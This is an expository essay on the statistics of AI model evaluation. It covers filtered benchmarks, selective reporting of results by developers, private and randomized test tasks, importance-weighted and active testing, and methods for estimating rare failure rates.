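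A better remedy is to set aside a random portion of the questions before filtering. With 200 of the original 1,000, the designer could estimate each model's score on the full set to within about 7 percentage points. That wouldn't separate two models with similar scores, but it would easily show that the model with 18% on the filtered test is as good as the one with 50%. If models already answer nearly all the original questions correctly, the random portion would mostly confirm that new models can still do what the old ones could, which is worth knowing because the filtered questions can't show it.

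Publishing the rejected questions would let other people measure a model's accuracy on the original, unfiltered set. The screening model would score about 82% on the 500 rejected questions, and averaging that with its 18% on the 500 kept questions gives the original 50%. If there are too many rejected questions to run, evaluators can run a random sample of them and weight its score by the share of the original set that was rejected.

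Some designers publish some of the problems that their filter removed. MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, has a test called Apex with 12 competition problems that every model failed when its designers tried them in August 2025. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena also publishes a shortlist of 48 problems that some but not all models failed. Neither set includes the problems that every model solved. For Humanity's Last Exam, publishing the rejected submissions would be of limited use unless the organisers first reviewed a random sample of them, because the submissions never reached the expert reviewers and many are probably faulty.

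### Decisions that a filtered test can inform

A high score on a filtered test is good evidence that a model can do what the questions require, provided that the answers are sound and the model hasn't seen them before. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but not the ability to do research independently.

A low score is much weaker evidence of inability. Suppose a company will add safeguards once a model can answer 40% of the questions in a dangerous field. If the company filters the questions with its own model, the model in the example scores 18% and the company adds no safeguards, although the model would have scored 50% on the full set.

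To measure progress, a developer should run the old model again on the filtered questions and compare the new model's score with that score instead of the one from screening. This removes the bias from regression to the mean. It doesn't remove the new model's advantage from making different mistakes than the old one, so the developer also needs some unfiltered questions.

Like debug testing, filtered questions also help the screening model's developer decide what to repair, because they show where the model fails. The developer should run each question several times before trying to fix anything, since 50 of the 500 failures in the example were on questions that the model usually gets right.

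## Developers who choose which results to show

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to publish its good test results and withhold the bad ones. Without falsifying anything, it can run a test several times and show only the best run, or pick prompts it knows the model handles well.

Suppose a regulator faces the release decision from earlier sections, with the same prior probability and losses. The developer runs five independent 300-conversation tests and shows the regulator one clean test if it gets any. An unsafe system produces at least one clean test with probability 1 − (1 − 0.049)⁵ ≈ 0.222, and an acceptable system almost always does. After a clean report, the probability that the system is unsafe is about 5.3%, compared with 1.6% if the developer had run only one test.

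| Tests run | Unsafe system has a clean test to show | Acceptable system has one | "Unsafe" after a clean report | Value if the regulator knows the number of tests | Value if the regulator assumes one random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 74.1% | 1.6% | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 93.3% | 2.5% | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| 5 | 22.2% | 99.9% | 5.3% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 39.5% | almost 100% | 9.0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
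| 50 | 91.9% | almost 100% | 18.7% | 0 | −10.4 |

With up to ten tests, a regulator who wrongly assumes the result came from a single random test does as well as one who knows how it was chosen. The first is overconfident, but both estimate a probability below the 9% threshold and release. From the eleventh test on, a clean report no longer justifies release, so the informed regulator ignores it, but the mistaken one still releases. With fifty tests, that mistake makes the expected loss 10.4 higher than with no report.

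A developer can do even more damage by choosing the prompts. If the developer picks prompts that any system would pass, a regulator who takes the report at face value will always release the system. The expected loss is then 20, which is 12 more than with no report.

The second row of the table is surprising, because the better of two tests is worth more to the regulator than a single random one. A single test needlessly delays an acceptable system about 26% of the time. A second chance reduces this to about 7%, which more than makes up for the extra unsafe systems that get through. (A regulator who saw both tests would do better still, with a value of about 6.7.)

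### When the best results are more informative than random ones

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies this effect in general by comparing the best *n* results out of *k* with *n* random results, for a reader who knows *k*. One example is the French *agrégation*, an exam for teachers in which candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. The examiners know that they are seeing the candidate's stronger subject, but they could learn either more or less about the candidate's ability from it than from a random subject.

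In the simplest case, the reader sees one result, which is the true quality plus random noise. Picking the best of *k* results raises the average noise, but a reader who knows *k* can allow for that. The value of the result then depends on whether selection also makes the noise more variable. If extremely lucky results are very rare, the best results of different batches tend to be about equally lucky, so selection makes the noise less variable. If such results are more common, the best one is often a fluke, and the reader can't tell how much luck raised it.

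The dividing line is the Gumbel distribution, F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), where F(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x. The best of *k* Gumbel noise terms has the distribution

F(x)^k = exp(−k e^(−x)) = F(x − ln k)

If the noise follows a standard Gumbel distribution, the best of *k* results has the same distribution moved up by ln *k*, so selection makes no difference to a reader who knows *k*. For other distributions, we can plot ln(−ln F(x)) against x, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise. The Gumbel distribution gives a straight line. If the curve bends downwards everywhere, as it does for normal noise, more selection always helps the reader. If it bends upwards everywhere, as it does for exponential noise, more selection always hurts. Di Tillio and colleagues need a somewhat stricter condition when the reader sees several results, but selection still helps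 with normal noise and hurts with exponential noise.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose good models score two units higher than bad ones on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The reader knows *k* and sets the pass mark so that 10% of bad models pass. The share of good models that fail is then:

| | One random result | Best of two | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | 23.6% | 12.7% | 0.9% |
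| Exponential noise | 26.1% | 38.5% | 44.7% |

With normal noise, the best of ten results has a standard deviation about 59% as large as that of a single result. As *k*, the number of results the developer chooses from, grows without limit, a reader who knows *k* can estimate the model's quality with an error that approaches zero.

The noise in a model's average score over many independent questions is roughly normally distributed, so showing the best of several runs of a long benchmark needn't harm a reader who knows how many runs there were. The release example is different because a test can't have fewer than zero failures. Once an unsafe system has been tested enough times to get a result with no failures, its report looks exactly like an acceptable system's. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), an earlier paper by the same three economists, models results as either good or bad and finds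 that selective reporting harms the reader if accepting the claim has a large enough downside.

Red teams usually report the worst results they can find instead of the best. Di Tillio and colleagues show that these two kinds of selection can't both be less informative than a random result. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to show the better or the worse of two results, and the reader doesn't know which it is, the reader is in effect seeing one random result. Telling the reader which it is can only help, so on average the better and worse results are at least as informative as a random one.

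All of this depends on the reader knowing how much selection there was. The 2018 draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* considers a reader who thinks *k* is equally likely to be one or two. If the noise is normally distributed, this reader does worse than one who knows *k*, but often still does better than with a random result.

Greater uncertainty about how many tests the developer ran can make a report useless. Suppose the regulator in the release example thinks the developer is equally likely to have run one test or fifty, whether or not the system is safe. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.56, which is above the maximum of 0.4 for release, so the report has no value. If the developer had to disclose the number of tests, the report would be worth 4.95 half the time and nothing otherwise, or about 2.5 on average.

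A reader who doesn't expect selection can still gain from a little of it, as the regulator does when there are two tests. Di Tillio and colleagues find the same for a reader who leans slightly towards rejection. But as *k* grows, such a reader ends up accepting everything.

### Do readers correct for selection?

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in a laboratory study also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested whether people make these corrections. Each of two bins held 50 balls, either all red or all blue with equal probability. One player, the researcher, chose a bin to open. The other, the evaluator, saw its colour and decided whether to accept the project. Accepting earned the evaluator one point for every red ball in the two bins, and rejecting earned a fixed 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher was paid only if the evaluator accepted.

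In the first half of the experiment, the researcher chose blindly which bin to open. The project was then worth 75 points on average if the opened bin was red and 25 if it was blue. In the second half, the researcher first learned the colour of one bin. The obvious strategy is to open that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue. With this strategy, the project is worth only 67 points on average if the opened bin is red, and nothing if it is blue, because both bins must then be blue.

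An evaluator who understands this should change behaviour in two cases. With 10 points for rejecting, the evaluator should stop accepting after a blue bin, and with 70 points, should stop accepting after a red one. In both cases, full correction would mean going from always accepting to never accepting. Degan and colleagues also ran a version in which a computer program played the researcher and always followed the obvious strategy. The evaluators accepted this often:

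| Case | Researcher | Bin chosen blindly | Bin chosen with inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bin, 10 points for rejecting | human | 60% | 43% |
| Blue bin, 10 points for rejecting | program | 88% | 37% |
| Red bin, 70 points for rejecting | human | 51% | 46% |
| Red bin, 70 points for rejecting | program | 65% | 46% |

Both changes were statistically significant with the program, but neither was with human researchers. Even with the program, the evaluators made only about half of the full correction in the first case and a fifth in the second.

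The first row is weaker evidence of naivety than it seems. Human researchers followed the obvious strategy only 84% of the time, so by Degan and colleagues' formula a blue bin was still worth about 12 points on average, and accepting was slightly better than taking the 10 points. With the program, accepting had no such justification, and evaluators gave up 10 points for nothing in 37% of the decisions. In the red case, evaluators who made the mistake lost only about 3 points on average, so they had little reason to think hard about it.

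When evaluators got 70 points for rejecting, inside knowledge raised the researchers' estimated chance of acceptance from 29% to 34%. If evaluators had fully corrected for that knowledge, the chance would have fallen to zero. Evaluators gained two or three points on average in the games with 10 and 40 points for rejecting, because the researcher's choice gave them useful information, but lost about 1.6 in the games with 70.

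The study was small, with 18 human pairs and another 18 evaluators who played against the program. Professional reviewers have more experience and more at stake than these evaluators did. But the evaluators were told that the researcher had inside knowledge, whereas readers of a developer's safety report may have to guess that the developer does.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people submit a prompt, compare two anonymous models' responses and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some developers test several private variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The site's stated policy didn't include this option.

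From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Including the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta had 43. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a company whose own models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.)

To measure how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

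The gap between the identical copies is about what we would expect from chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10.7 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high by chance.

Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differ in quality, which makes the gain larger. Their figures are hard to reconcile, because the paper's summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from testing 20.

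Some of the gain in score may be real, because a developer that tries 27 variants and releases the best one probably gives its users a better model than if it had picked one at random. The part due to luck doesn't help users, and a reader who doesn't know the number of variants can't subtract it. Even a real improvement is misleading if the public can't use the variant that earned the score, and Singh and colleagues say the site didn't guarantee public access to that variant.

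Private testing also gives developers more data about what the site's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site. In an experiment, they increased the share of this data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it benefited little on other tasks. So a developer that knows what a test is like can also train a model for it.

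### Tests that developers cannot predict

An evaluator could try to prevent this by keeping its tasks private and drawing them at random. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this idea with a model in which society cares about many tasks, the evaluator knows only some of them, and the developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer trains for that list and has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator tests a random task from a private list, the developer trains for whatever it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

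The benefit depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most 4B × D, where B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on the same task, and D measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from the tasks' real importance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the loss can never exceed B, the bound is informative only when D is below a quarter. A developer that correctly guesses which tasks the evaluator has overlooked can still neglect them.

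Repeated testing reveals the list. If the evaluator uses *k* tasks in each round, the variance of the score is roughly proportional to 1/*k*, so more tasks give a more reliable score. But they also show the developer more of the evaluator's list. In the paper's model, where the developer's initial beliefs match the tasks' real importance, the bound after *t* rounds is:

4B × kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks, the bound stops being informative once the developer has seen 134 of the evaluator's draws. That takes 134 rounds with one task per round, but only nine rounds with 16.

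The evaluator can counter this by continually looking for neglected tasks and adding them, for example after users complain. The faster it adds them, the more tasks it can safely reveal. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of tasks to reveal per round. With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 10% per round and a standard deviation of 0.5 between task scores, the result is three or four. The standard error would then be about 27 percentage points, far too large to rank similar models. The formula simply adds the score's variance to a measure of how far the developer can exploit the test, so an evaluator who needs reliable rankings should give the variance more weight.

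They also tried the method on simulated developers, using data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. From 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions, they estimated eight underlying skills and how much each question depends on them. They built a pool of 400 tasks, of which the evaluator knew only the 90 that depended on four of the skills. Each developer had to divide a fixed training budget among all eight skills.

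When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the hidden skills no matter how many tasks there were. With random private tasks, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result for society. Over 200 rounds without correction, the developer increasingly specialised in what the evaluator tested, and did so faster when each round revealed more tasks. With correction, specialisation peaked and then declined.

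The experiment supports the reasoning but doesn't show how companies would respond, because it took the skills from real data and the developers' behaviour from the model's assumptions. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check, and keeping them private does not stop a developer from publishing only its best score.

### Pre-registration, full disclosure and outside testers

Pre-registration means the developer publicly commits to a test before running it and reports the result whatever it is. In the release example, pre-registering one test instead of choosing a clean result from five tests to show raises the value of the report from 3.5 to 4.95.

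Private practice runs don't undermine a registered test if the test uses new random conversations, because an unsafe system that got lucky in practice is no more likely to pass a fresh test. But if the developer already has the conversations, it can practise on them and register the test only once it knows the model will pass. The register also has to show which tests never produced a report. Otherwise the developer could register fifty tests and publish the results of only one.

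Full disclosure is worth more because the regulator can use every run. Five tests give 1,500 conversations, and the best policy is to release the system if it fails in five or fewer of them. The value is then about 7.9, compared with 8 for a perfect test. Disclosing only the number of runs is less useful, but it prevents the worst mistake, because a regulator who knows there were fifty tests will ignore the clean one and avoid the loss of 10.4.

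In theory, developers might disclose every result voluntarily if the regulator knows how many runs there were. If it knows there were five and sees four, it will assume that the fifth was bad, so a developer whose fifth run was decent will show it too. Di Tillio and colleagues trace this argument to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. The argument fails if the regulator doesn't know the number of runs, because a developer with a single clean run then looks the same as one hiding 49 others. An evaluation service that logged every run could provide that number.

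Di Tillio and colleagues also describe a case for limited disclosure. If results take a lot of work to read and the developer can run extra tests cheaply, a reader may do best to ask for one result and let the developer choose it from many. The developer then pays for most of the testing. This works when the noise is normally distributed and the reader can infer from the cost of the tests how many the developer ran. It would be a bad rule for clean safety tests, where every system looks the same after enough attempts.

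When an outsider chooses the prompts, the developer can no longer use ones that any system would pass, which was its most damaging option. But the developer may still be able to choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena's prompts came from its users, and developers could still choose among their scores. A developer could likewise hire five auditors and publish only the most favorable report.

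Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. With three identical copies, the gain from luck would be about 9 points instead of 21. But a developer could still test one batch after another, so permanently publishing every score is more important than the limit. The site could also collect new votes on the variant the developer picks and base the published score on those alone, which would remove the gain from luck no matter how many variants the developer tried.

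## Test items chosen by an algorithm and reweighted

An evaluator can favour some test items over others and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as every item had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts but can test only 80, because an expert has to check each response. A program flags 50 of the prompts as risky. The developer tests 40 flagged and 40 unflagged prompts, drawn at random within each group.

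| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the set | 50 | 950 |
| Prompts tested | 40 | 40 |
| Failures found | 12 | 1 |
| Prompts that each tested one represents | 1.25 | 23.75 |
| Estimated failures in the set | 15 | 23.75 |

The raw failure rate is 13 out of 80, or 16%. This greatly overestimates the rate for the whole set, because half of the tested prompts were flagged, compared with only 5% of the set. The weighted estimate is 38.75 failures per 1,000 prompts, or 3.9%.

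The one unflagged failure accounts for 61% of that estimate. The estimate would have been 1.5% without it and 6.3% with a second unflagged failure. If the true failure rates are 30% and 2.5%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, nearly all of it from the unflagged group. Testing 80 prompts drawn at random from the whole set would have given a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the developer would have gotten a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the flags.

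The flags do help when the tests are split differently between flagged and unflagged prompts. Dividing a population into groups and sampling each at random is called stratified sampling. The most precise split, called Neyman allocation, makes the number of tests in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. Here that means 11 flagged prompts and 69 unflagged ones. The standard error falls to about 1.8 points, which would take about 100 prompts if they were drawn at random without using the flags.

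### The weighted estimator

The evaluator can also give each item its own chance of selection. Let *N* be the number of items in the set, Lᵢ the loss on item *i* (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, in the simplest case), and *R* the average loss over the set. The evaluator makes *M* draws, each of which picks item *i* with probability qᵢ, and an item can come up more than once. The estimate of *R* is:

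(1/M) × Σ Lᵢ / (N qᵢ), summed over the draws

The importance weight 1/(N qᵢ) is the probability of picking an item in a uniform random draw, 1/N, divided by its actual probability of selection, qᵢ. An item with twice the uniform chance of selection counts half as much. The expected value of one weighted draw is the sum of qᵢ × Lᵢ/(N qᵢ) over all items. The qᵢ cancels and leaves *R*, so the estimate is unbiased even if the evaluator chose the probabilities badly, as long as every item with a nonzero loss had some chance of selection.

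Bad probabilities do increase the variance, which is:

(1/M) × [ Σ Lᵢ² / (N² qᵢ) − R² ], summed over all *N* items

The variance is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to Lᵢ. Every weighted draw then equals *R* exactly, so a single test would be enough. This requires already knowing the losses, but it shows why an evaluator should draw items with a large expected loss more often.

Choosing test cases where failures are more likely can make a test much more valuable. In the earlier example, every failure happened in one kind of conversation. An unsafe system failed in all conversations of that kind, and an acceptable one failed in a tenth of them. If a developer knew this and could recognise the risky kind, testing just one such conversation would have a value of 7.2, compared with 4.95 for testing 300 random ones.

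When the result is pass or fail, choosing items in strict proportion to expected loss puts too many draws on the items most likely to fail. If the evaluator knows only each item's probability of failure, qᵢ should be proportional to the square root of that probability. In the example with the flags, strict proportion would allocate about 31 of 80 draws to flagged prompts and be no more precise than random sampling. Using square roots would allocate about 12 and cut the variance by a fifth.

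### Failures that the selector rates as safe

Suppose the set of 1,000 prompts contains ten on which the system always fails, but the selection program scores them as safe and gives each a hundredth of the chance it would have in a random draw. The chance of picking any of the ten in 80 draws is about 0.8%. More than 99% of the time, then, the estimated failure rate is one percentage point too low, and no one could tell from the results. If one of the ten is picked, its weight of 100 adds 125 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased because these errors cancel out on average, but no single set of draws gives an estimate close to the true rate.

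The usual protection against the selector's mistakes is to draw some items at random. If half the draws are random, no weight can exceed 2, and the chance of picking at least one of the ten prompts rises to about 33%. More random draws give better protection but leave fewer draws for the items the selector scores as informative.

### Active testing

Evaluators normally don't want to test the same item twice, but when tested items are excluded from later draws, the simple importance weights no longer give an unbiased estimate. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth solved this problem in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021) while studying how to choose training data. After each draw, their first estimator adds the losses from earlier draws to an estimate of the total loss on all the other items, based on the newest item's weighted loss. It then averages the results across draws. This estimator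 is unbiased, but it gives earlier items more weight than later ones even if the evaluator picks at random.

Their improved version removes that imbalance and usually has a lower variance. The item drawn at step *m* gets the weight:

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

Here q_m is the probability the evaluator assigned to this item at that step, and N − m + 1 is the number of items still available. If the evaluator picks uniformly at random, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With 80 tests from 1,000 items, an item that had half the chance it would have had under uniform picking gets a weight of 1.92 if it is drawn first and 2 if it is drawn last. If the evaluator ends up testing the whole set, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the exact average.

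The selection probabilities can depend on earlier results, so the evaluator can adjust which items are more likely to be chosen as the test proceeds. Adaptive selection is harmless in itself, as long as the evaluator records the probabilities at each step.

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applied this estimator to evaluation. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts the correct answer for each unlabelled item. The evaluator then favours items where the surrogate's predictions imply a high expected loss for the tested model, obtains their labels, and may retrain the surrogate on them. For the same precision, this method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two image-recognition datasets, and about half as many on a harder one, CIFAR-100.

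Choosing test items by algorithm did worse than random sampling in one experiment, where an image classifier trained on only 250 examples served as its own surrogate, the model that decides which items to test. A model that is confidently wrong about an image will rate it as a low priority for testing. A random forest, a simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate there because its mistakes differed from the classifier's. So a developer shouldn't let a model choose its own test items, even though this takes the least computation.

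### Savings on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label would take a great deal of computation with large language models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and did not update the surrogate after that. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 could choose test items for the 70-billion-parameter version. Across four text-classification datasets, the typical squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling, so the same accuracy would need roughly a third fewer labels.

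The method failed when Berrada and colleagues used the larger Llama 2 model to select film reviews for its own evaluation, because some reviews in the dataset were mislabelled. They found that 67% of the 136 reviews with the highest losses had wrong labels, and removing all 136 solved the problem. Wrong labels probably had this effect because a review the model is confident about has a low chance of selection and so gets a large weight if selected. If its label is wrong, it also has a high loss. In the example with the flags, if the one unflagged failure were a judge's mistake, the estimate would drop from 3.9% to 1.5%. An evaluator should therefore recheck the failures with the largest weights first.

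In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the method to models that write out their answers. Two versions with importance weights did no better than random sampling. The surrogate and the tested model often differed in which questions were hard for them, so questions that the surrogate wrongly marked as easy received huge weights.

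Kossen's and Berrada's groups may have seen less of this problem partly because they reported median errors over many runs. A few runs that go badly wrong hardly change a median, but they count in full toward the mean squared errors that Liu and colleagues reported.

Their solution was to go back to stratified sampling. A small model answers each question ten times, and the questions are sorted into five groups by how much its answers differ in meaning. The evaluator tests more questions from the groups where the answers vary, but picks at random within each group. All the questions in a group have the same weight, so a single misjudged question can't dominate the estimate as easily. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, however poor, as long as the evaluator tests at least one question from each group. (Estimating the error as well takes at least two.)

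The method reduced the number of labels needed by between 15% and 28% on four benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 questions instead of 30. In a separate comparison, its mean squared error was 83.7% of that for random sampling. Knowing the true spread of results in each group would have lowered this only to 82.8%, so most of the remaining error comes from the grouping.

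Much larger savings are possible if many other models have already taken the same test. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used the results of about 2,200 older models to predict which questions each of 2,200 newer ones would answer correctly. Their estimate is the average prediction for the whole set plus a weighted correction based on the questions tested:

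(average of all predictions) + (1/M) × Σ (result − prediction) / (N qᵢ)

The tests only have to correct the predictions, so the method favours questions whose outcome is uncertain over those the model will probably fail. With complete records for the older models, it was as precise as random sampling with four to five times as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions gave the same precision as about 7,500 drawn at random. On a benchmark with no past results, where the predictions had to come from a different benchmark, the gain was at most a factor of 1.32. Wu and colleagues expect no improvement over random sampling when no useful information is available.

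### How far to trust the error estimates

A developer deciding whether to release a system also needs to know how far off the estimate might be. Wu and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, including for newer models and models of different ability. At the smallest budgets, this rate was less than one percentage point below 95%.

These intervals rely on an approximation that improves with more tests. Wu and colleagues also used a standard inequality to calculate an interval that is guaranteed at any sample size. With 1,200 questions, it extended 157 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is useless for a score between 0 and 100%. Sharper guarantees may be possible, but for now the evidence for the narrow intervals comes mostly from experiments.

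Berrada and colleagues estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted losses. They report that nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. They acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee. Resampling also can't reveal a failure that the run never found, so it would give no warning about the ten prompts in the earlier example.

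An evaluator who stops as soon as the interval looks narrow enough needs a different kind of interval, because the usual guarantee assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct intervals that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops. In one of their methods, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible score, and a score drops out of the 95% interval once the gambler betting against it has multiplied the initial stake by 20. If some questions have a tiny chance of selection, one of them could be drawn and receive a very large weight, so the gambler has to bet cautiously and the interval narrows slowly.

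In the simulations, no selection rule was best in every setting, and plain random sampling was often competitive. The results are preliminary and use synthetic data. Still, a developer with no past results has little reason to use anything more complicated than random or stratified sampling.

### Why red-team results cannot be reweighted afterwards

All these methods need the probability that the evaluator would pick each item. A human red-teamer thinks of a prompt, reads the response and tries something else, and nobody knows how likely they were to choose each prompt. Prompts that would never occur to the team have a probability of zero, and no weighting can make up for their absence. Farquhar and colleagues show that leaving such items out makes the estimate too low, on average, by their total loss divided by *N*.

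Suppose the developer in the first example had the same 80 results, with 13 failures, but no record of how the prompts were chosen. The other 920 prompts could all pass or all fail, so the failure rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1.3% to 93.3%. In the first example, random selection within the two groups allowed the developer to treat the tested prompts as representative of the rest.

Sorting the red team's prompts into topics and weighting each topic by its share of real use may not recover the weights, because the prompts within a topic may be harder or easier than the ones users send, as with the medical questions in the first section. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) describes 1,250 conversations for which annotators wrote the prompts to cover four kinds of harm at four levels of severity, and states that the collection does not estimate how common harm is in natural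 traffic. Reweighting the categories wouldn't provide that estimate unless the prompts within each category also resembled real ones.

A program that picks prompts from a fixed list can avoid the problem by logging the probability of picking each one. The resulting estimate describes the list, so it applies to deployment only if the list is a random sample of real use or the evaluator knows how to weight it. Online platforms can start from their own traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that uses machine learning to guide its sampling and a language model to label the content it picks. The system produces daily estimates of how much content breaks the rules, with confidence intervals.

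### A random sample beside the chosen cases

A developer with a human red team can estimate the failure rate in deployment from a separate random sample of real conversations. The two sets of results should stay separate. If the red team finds 13 failures in 80 prompts and the random sample has 3 in 300, the estimate is 1%. Pooling them gives 4.2%, which doesn't estimate anything useful.

Both sets can still inform the same decision. In the release example, 300 random conversations are worth 4.95, and a red-team campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones is worth 5.2. If their results are independent once we know whether the system is safe, together they are worth about 6.5. The best policy is to release if the red team finds nothing and the random sample has at most one failure. A developer who doesn't know the red team's elicitation rates can still rely on the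 4.95 from the random sample.

The random sample is also a check on the red team. If it contains eight failures and the red team had already found failures like only two of them, the team is probably missing most of the failures that users encounter. The red team's discoveries can in turn improve the next measurement. The developer can train a program to flag real conversations that resemble those discoveries, then sample the flagged and unflagged groups at random, as in the first example. This shows how often users run into the problems the red team found, which the red team's own prompts cannot show.

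However, a random sample of practical size will probably miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations has a 0.3% chance of appearing in a sample of 300. A sample of ordinary traffic also contains few determined attackers, so it can't replace the red team's evidence about what such attackers could achieve.

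## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A chatbot that fails in one conversation in a million will fail about 100 times in a deployment of 100 million conversations, but a random test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of showing even one failure. Measuring the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 100 million random tests, as many as there are conversations in the deployment. A red team may find the failure much sooner, but that doesn't show how many users will run into it.

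Even a rough estimate of the rate would help. Suppose an unsafe system fails once in a million conversations and an acceptable one once in ten million, with the same prior probability and losses as in the earlier release decision. By the formula for clean results, the developer would need about a million clean random conversations to justify release. An estimate that is within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time would be worth about 4.1. One that is within a factor of three would be worth about 7.5, close to the 8 for a perfect test. (This assumes normal errors on a logarithmic scale.)

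Researchers have tried two ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from relatively few samples. One is to sample from a process that fails more often, then reweight the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. The other is to measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate to the worst query in a much larger deployment.

### Rare outputs over random inputs

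The weighted estimator from the previous section also works here. It weights each failure by its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the process that produced it. It is hard to build a second process that fails half the time and produces the different failures in the same proportions as the original. With such a process, 100 samples would give a standard error of 10% of the true failure rate, however rare failures are under the original process.

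In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) drew random inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. For each distribution, they asked how often a small language model would rate one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. The model's output for any given input was fixed, so the only randomness was in the choice of input.

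Both importance-sampling methods use the model's gradients to favour inputs that make the target token more likely, so they need access to the model's weights. One method adjusts the frequency of each input token separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs. The first did better on the smallest models and the second on larger ones, probably because larger models' outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

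The true rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, while each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Both methods clearly beat plain sampling, which would almost never have produced the target token in 65,536 runs. The measured rates are imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

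Wu and Hilton also tried estimating the rate without finding any failing inputs. Their best method of this kind splits the model's internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method did worse than importance sampling but could still be useful where searching for failing inputs is hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but it's easy to estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random.

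They point out that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if the evaluator can calculate the probability ratios, which is possible when a search program does the red-teaming but not when humans do.

### A modified copy of the model

A model that samples its words at random can respond safely to a prompt a million times and then fail. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often this happens for one fixed prompt. They train a copy of the model to fail more often, penalise it for drifting too far from the original, and reweight its outputs to correct for the difference between the two models. This method requires access to the model's weights.

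The penalty is there because the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 50 tokens, the weight is about 117. Small differences between the copy and the original can therefore cause a few responses with very large weights to determine most of the estimate.

The main tests were on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion. A response usually counted as a "failure" if it contained a particular token, and failure rates were as low as one in a billion. For 50-token responses from GPT-2 and rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. The saving was about 950-fold after accounting for training the copy.

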